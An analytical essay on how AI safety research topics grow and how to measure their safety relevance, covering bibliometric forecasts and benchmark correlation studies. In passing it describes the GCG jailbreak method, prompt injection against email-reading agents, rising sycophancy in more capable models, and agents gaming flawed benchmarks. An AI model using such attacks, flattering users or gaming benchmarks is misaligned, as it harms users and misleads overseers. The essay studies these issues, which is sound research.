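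An analyst can get a rising or a falling curve for robustness research by choosing how to define it. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, mapped 24,445 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2024 and found that adversarial examples had lost popularity. But *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in papers and citations between 2020 and 2025. The findings are compatible if work on image perturbations became less popular while work on the safety of language models grew.

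The start date makes an even larger difference for preference alignment. If the wave began in 2017, with the first RLHF experiments, and follows the same course as fairness and explainability, its share should have peaked in 2024 or 2025 and already be falling. If it began in 2022, with InstructGPT and ChatGPT, its share should peak in 2029 or 2030.

Dating all the waves by the same rule would help. Dating them from the take-off, when many researchers joined, would move the start of adversarial robustness to about 2016, leave fairness and explainability where they are, and put preference alignment in 2022. Dating them from the first influential paper would keep robustness in 2013 but move fairness back to 2012 or earlier and preference alignment to 2017. Under this second rule, the share of fairness papers peaked in year 12 instead of year 8, and the predicted peak for preference alignment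 could fall anywhere from 2024 to 2029.

The take-off is the better starting point for forecasting paper counts, because a topic can stay tiny for years after its first paper. Using it favours a 2022 start and a later peak. However, it also requires judging when "many" researchers had joined, and doing that properly would require yearly counts of RLHF papers from 2021 to 2025.

### What limits the comparison

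Three waves are too few for a statistical forecast, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because they became large. A fair sample would also include topics that looked promising and then stalled, such as many of the 52 false alarms from 2022.

Age is also hard to separate from calendar year. Fairness and explainability both start in 2016 in the table, so both reach year 7 in 2023 and year 8 in 2024. Their shares may have peaked then because the topics were seven or eight years old, or because language models changed the whole field at that time. The AI Index counts for fairness and for security and safety both nearly doubled in 2024, although the two waves began in different years, which suggests that calendar year had an effect. If so, the peak ages of earlier waves are little help in predicting the peak of a topic that owes its present form to language models.

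The conferences grew at different speeds during each wave. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2023, while explainability was gaining share, but by 58% in 2026, which made gaining share much harder. One remedy is to report relative growth. *From inference to prediction* (2026) divides the growth of machine-learning techniques by the growth of all research in a discipline, so a value of 1 means they grew equally fast. Deep learning has stayed above 1 in every discipline since about 2015, while linear and logistic regression have fallen below it in the health and social sciences. Relative growth corrects for the growth of the venue, but it still measures share, so it does not show whether the number of papers fell.

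AI-assisted writing weakens the link between the number of papers and the number of researchers. If language models let each author write 30% more papers, a topic could lose 20% of its authors and still publish 4% more. The epidemic models describe people, so counts of active authors would now test them better than counts of papers. In the 2008 study, Bettencourt and colleagues found that a field's yearly number of new papers was proportional to its number of new authors raised to a fixed power. For quantum computing after its take-off, the power was 1.37, so twice as many new authors meant about 2.6 times as many new papers. For prions, it was 0.78, so twice as many new authors meant about 1.7 times as many. If that relationship suddenly changed for AI topics, it would suggest that writing tools had inflated the paper counts.

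Commercial use may be the largest difference between preference alignment and the earlier waves. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) found that AI research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. Companies specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, rather than in the social and ethical implications of AI. Their influence should favour preference alignment, since every developer of a chatbot needs some way to shape its answers, whereas few companies depended on a new fairness criterion. But commercial value also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods secret. If they do, the number of papers could level off while the research continues to grow.

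### Predictions for 2027 to 2029

Three hypotheses about preference alignment are worth testing. The first is that it follows the same curve as fairness and explainability, starting from its take-off in 2022. The second is that it follows a faster curve, like that of diffusion models, and its share has already peaked. The third is that it is absorbed into general post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. Preferences would then be one ingredient among several, alongside verifiable rewards and rubrics.

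The data from Khanbayov and Kurban contain a precedent for absorption. Papers at ACL labelled "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, after which the broader label "large language models" took over. Almost everyone was still using pre-trained models, so the older label no longer distinguished one paper from another. Neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, are an example of replacement. CVPR papers on them peaked at 31 in 2023 and then declined as many researchers switched to 3D Gaussian splatting.

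To compare the hypotheses, the table starts from a rough estimate of 250 preference-alignment papers at ICLR 2026 and assumes that ICLR grows by 30% a year, to about 11,800 papers in 2029. If preference alignment kept the same share of papers, it would have about 550 that year.

| Hypothesis | Share of ICLR, 2027–2029 | Papers at ICLR 2029 | What the papers would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same curve | Rises to between 5.6% and 7.5% | 650 to 890 | New preference methods remain a topic of their own |
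| Faster curve | Falls to between 1.9% and 3.4% | 230 to 400 | Few papers of any kind train on preferences |
| Absorption | Falls for papers labelled RLHF or DPO; steady or rising for all papers that train on preferences | 230 to 400 with the label; 550 or more in all | Preferences combined with rubrics and automatic checks |

The same-curve range applies the rates at which the shares of fairness and explainability grew between years 4 and 7. The faster-curve range applies the yearly loss of share after the peak, about 10% for diffusion models and 26% for explainability. The absorption figures assume that labelled papers decline at the same rates. All these figures illustrate what each hypothesis implies, and a different growth rate for ICLR would change all the paper counts.

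ICLR 2027 will provide the first check if someone repeats the 2026 count with the same keywords and removes the papers on jailbreaks and unlearning. A share well above 5% would favour the same curve. A lower share would count against it only if the wave began in 2022, because the same curve started in 2017 also predicts a decline by now.

Both the faster curve and absorption predict a falling keyword count, so such a fall could not distinguish them. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to randomly sample post-training papers from each year, read the methods sections and record whether the reward came from human comparisons, a model's imitation of them, a rubric or an automatic check. The faster curve predicts that human comparisons and model imitations of them will both become rare, while absorption predicts that they will remain common, alongside rubrics and automatic checks, in papers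 whose titles and abstracts never mention preferences. The shift in keywords from RLHF to GRPO fits either prediction, because GRPO can use any of these four reward sources.

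## What happens to safety relevance as a topic grows

Even an accurate forecast of paper counts would not show a topic's safety relevance, which is how much the work helps prevent serious harm from AI systems. A paper that leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw counts the same as a paper that nobody uses.

### Labels and definitions

Counting only papers about "safety" does not solve the problem, because definitions of the term are broad. Toner and Acharya define AI safety as research to "identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". This definition covers both a recommender that suggests the wrong films and an agent that sabotages its operators. The keyword "safety" is no more selective. CSET found it scattered across AI research, along with "robustness" and "reliability", which suggests that researchers use these terms as general measures of quality. "Explainability"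 and "privacy", however, were concentrated in fewer clusters.

Researchers also disagree about what makes work relevant to safety. One consideration for inclusion in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, was whether a paper would exist if nobody were worried about such systems. By that test, one of the database's compilers called papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and leaned towards leaving them out. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, instead proposes testing whether work improves safety more than it improves general capability. A bank's research on resisting fraud could fail the first test and pass the second.

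The ideal measure of safety relevance would be the harm prevented, but analysts rely on indirect measures because nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the research. Stanford HAI cites 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but people also used AI much more.

### Who does the work

The 2026 classification of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS includes a count of safety papers with links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A text search found the listed names, and a language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text (16%) had one.

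Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, so an average over several years is a better comparison. Over all eight years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link. Before 2026, about 450 of 1,350 did, or a third, and the proportion in 2026 was about half that. The number of linked papers still rose thirty-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of other safety papers rose from 4 to 804.

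The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. A larger risk is that the list omits new safety organisations. Their papers would then count as outside work, and the proportion would fall even if nothing else had changed.

Affiliation is also better evidence of why people did the work than of whether it improves safety. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", which means treating a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook safety research that lacks such an affiliation. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found universities at the centre of the network. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the rest, and many in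 that group had moved between universities and companies. A university paper with no listed organisation may therefore come from someone who trained at one.

### Judging papers one at a time

The conference classification also uses a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to each safety paper. A falling average would be more direct evidence of dilution than a change in affiliations. But the score doesn't measure whether a paper's method works, and authors can make the same work look more central by describing it in safety terms.

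The classification does not score how much each paper bears on existential risk, because language models did this poorly and even people's judgements could be contradictory. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* includes a model's scores for novelty and applicability, but advises readers not to rely much on them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how reliable such judgements are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research. For each research question, four experienced safety researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% for revised judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether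 a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with confident scores at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these clearer cases was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When the proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

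A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might improve agreement, but anyone rating thousands of papers would have little time for each. Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals because they have results.

Ratings this unreliable could still reveal a trend, since random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of papers. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If they prefer fashionable topics, an older topic will appear to lose relevance even if its papers are as useful as before.

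### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers often present a higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues tested whether such scores rise simply because models become more capable. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Write B_ij for the rescaled score of model i on test j. A standard method, principal component analysis, then finds the weights w_j that make the weighted total vary most between models:

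capability score of model i = sum over all tests j of w_j × B_ij

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. The last step was to rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and to compare the rankings. For n models with no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / ( n × (n² − 1) )

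Here, d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If they rank 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, the sum is 26 and ρ is −0.3.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests. The average correlation between the capability tests was 0.68. The team treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

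| Topic | Correlation above 0.6 | Correlation below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (0.79), Chatbot Arena (0.62) | None |
| Robustness | ImageNet-A (0.98), ANLI (0.82), AdvGLUE (0.66) | Three sets of jailbreaks (−0.28 to −0.43), gradient attacks on images (−0.42) |
| Bias | BBQ with clear context (0.77), Winogender (0.76) | Discrim-Eval (0.33), CrowS-Pairs (0.29), BBQ with ambiguous context (−0.37) |

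Around half of all the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. Explainability is missing because it had no well-established benchmark to test.

The robustness benchmarks ANLI and ImageNet-A are fixed collections of examples that fooled earlier models, and newer models get more of them right as they improve in general. Jailbreaks and gradient attacks did not become less effective against more capable models. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method, uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, much as older attacks use them to choose changes to pixels.

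The preference benchmarks reward whichever answer people, or a model imitating them, like better. People like competent answers, so a higher score is weak evidence of greater safety. This is an objection to the benchmarks more than to preference training, since neither benchmark was designed to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Capability had a correlation of −0.67 with scores on a test of sycophancy, so more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's preferred answer. Scale was making this fault worse, at least among the models of 2024.

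A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as developers build larger models, so extra research on it adds less, even if the property is important. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, therefore advises researchers to focus on problems that scale does not solve. This inference could be wrong, because companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case the correlation would partly reflect that spending.

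A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have one too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data and found that many of the benchmarks that did not correlate with capability did not correlate with one another either, except for the three jailbreak tests. The others may measure separate safety properties, or some may measure very little.

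### Later tests of the correlation method

Later studies confirm that some safety scores correlate only weakly with capability, but the result depends on the metric and the models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by the Chatbot Arena score, which Ren and colleagues had examined as an alignment benchmark.

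*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the proportion of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge can therefore look like a capability test or a separate safety test, depending on which score the developer reports.

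R-Judge's headline score has a more basic problem. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With p = 0.527, the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

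Small samples of models can also mislead. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful work, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with the 26 models that Ren and colleagues had, chance can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.4, so the exact values in the right-hand column of the table mean little.

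The relation between jailbreak safety and capability may also have changed. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between the two in 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and 0.34 when they expanded the set to 41. The earlier study found negative correlations, so jailbreak safety may have begun to improve with scale. But the studies used different tests, and the increase from 0.08 to 0.34 could be due to chance.

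Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks for the same property give consistent results in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that remained after removing those with formatting problems or little variation. Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for bias or for refusing harmful requests often did not. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

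Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Since bias benchmarks correlate only weakly with each other, a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on another. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are faulty, because bias may consist of several things that need not vary together.

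### What developers report

A benchmark can help prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. Stanford HAI checked which public benchmarks developers had reported for seven leading models of 2025. Almost all the developers reported results on standard capability tests, but most of the entries for nine responsible-AI benchmarks were empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the nine. According to Desai and colleagues, companies that report a bias benchmark often report only BBQ accuracy, so the bias score readers are most likely to see partly measures reasoning.

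A company with an empty entry may still have run the test. Developers run their own evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. They have also become less open overall. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

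Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, because companies withhold the material needed to check them. If they are right, the public record is weakest where research would matter most. The benchmarks companies report show which public tests they are willing to be compared on, but not how much published research influences their decisions to release a model.

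### Four outcomes for a maturing topic

None of these measures tracks safety relevance year by year, but they can help distinguish four things that may happen as a topic matures. A topic can go through more than one of them.

Dilution happens when newcomers join for reasons other than safety and the average paper becomes less relevant. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. Total relevance can still rise during dilution. Suppose a paper linked to a safety organisation is worth 1 unit and any other safety paper 0.25. With the conference numbers above, the average falls from 0.67 in 2019 to 0.37 in 2026, while the total rises from 6 to about 350. The newcomers do damage only if they take up reviewers, money or attention that better work needed. Carlini believed this had happened with reviewers of defences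 against adversarial examples.

Dilution would be less plausible if raters who did not know the authors' affiliations scored outside papers as highly as linked ones, or if safety teams adopted methods from both groups equally often. Of the three earlier waves, explainability fits dilution best, because it spread through applied journals and few papers tested their explanations on people. The fit is imperfect because dilution requires the core to be more relevant initially, and much early explainability research was about loans and medical diagnoses, with no connection to advanced AI.

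A benchmark can also replace the problem it was meant to represent. Researchers need a number to compare methods, reviewers reward improvements in that number, and people gradually stop asking whether it still reflects the harm. Ren and colleagues describe this happening in research on corrupted images, such as blurred photographs. Early researchers used measures that corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later work increasingly used measures that did not, so a model could appear more robust just because it was more accurate in general.

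*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had defined in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a simple proportion, such as how often an attack succeeded, that did not account for how serious each failure was. Such proportions also do not account for how often users make each kind of request. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate and toxicity. Those requests were also nearly three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives about 1.1 unsafe answers on self-harm and 6.9 on hate and toxicity per 100,000 requests of all kinds, a six-fold difference.

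Evidence that scores predict how systems fare against new attacks or in real use would count against replacement. Adversarial robustness fits replacement well, because many researchers kept working on small perturbations while others disputed whether real attackers needed them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of Toner and Acharya's study, suggested that the heavy emphasis on adversarial examples might point to a gap in robustness research. In the correlation results, however, robustness to gradient attacks did not simply track capability, so the test still measured a separate property, and researchers disputed whether it mattered. Fairness research shows a similar pattern where new methods compete on the same few datasets.

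In the third outcome, companies absorb a topic into product engineering. Methods that were once research become routine steps in building a system, and engineers have little reason to publish about them. The number of papers may then fall while the methods protect more people than before. But companies choose which problems to work on, and they have less reason to address harms to people who aren't their customers. If companies dropped a protection when it became expensive or unpopular, or never used it outside a legal settlement, that would be evidence that they had not absorbed the topic.

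Fairness is the closest match, but only a partial one. Meta added a fairness measure to its advertising system, but did so to settle a lawsuit. Businesses' work on fairness risks also declined in 2025. Companies have adopted some fairness methods without making a lasting commitment to fairness.

The fourth outcome is renewed relevance, when a change in AI systems makes an old problem matter more. Adversarial robustness is the clearest case, because prompt injection against an agent that reads a user's email can do more harm than fooling an early image classifier could. GCG adapted an old technique to the new systems.

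If recent work made no use of the earlier methods, findings or people, it would be better to call it a new topic with an old name. Yu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that knowledge from an older field carries over automatically when it becomes relevant again. Only 5 of the 210 benchmarks mainly tested for problems that were well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely considered in safety testing, such as the loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data.

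### The case for growth

A large field can be useful to safety even if most of its papers are not, so critics of dilution may be measuring the wrong thing. Growth brings in people who may later work on more serious problems. Carlini, for example, spent years breaking defences for image classifiers and now works at Anthropic. Newcomers are also unlikely to be leaving better safety work. The clusters Toner and Acharya studied contained just over 15,000 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million in AI research as a whole, so most newcomers would probably have worked on something unrelated to safety.

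The argument from standards has less support. In Stanford HAI's survey of businesses, 36% said that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, influenced their responsible-AI practices in 2025, and 33% said the same of the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both were new to the survey that year. The share of businesses with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. A large research field probably makes such standards easier to write, but the survey does not show how much published papers contributed to them or whether the standards made any system safer.

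Tools offer more direct evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that work as alignment researchers, each trying to fix one fault in a model. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, tests it on safety benchmarks and tries again. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. They needed existing literature and benchmarks, and a small field would have supplied far less of both.

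Anthropic considers this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a person who might miss an error. This reliance on benchmarks makes their quality more important, because an agent that can try hundreds of methods will find ways to raise its score on a flawed benchmark much faster than human researchers did.

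Tracing the safeguards in current AI systems back to the research behind them would test the case for growth better than counting papers. For each safeguard, an analyst could check whether the researchers belonged to safety organisations and whether they wrote the work before or after its topic became popular. If much of the research came from outsiders who joined during the boom, the falling proportion of linked papers would be weak evidence that the topic had lost relevance. Companies would have to disclose more about their safeguards for anyone to do this well.
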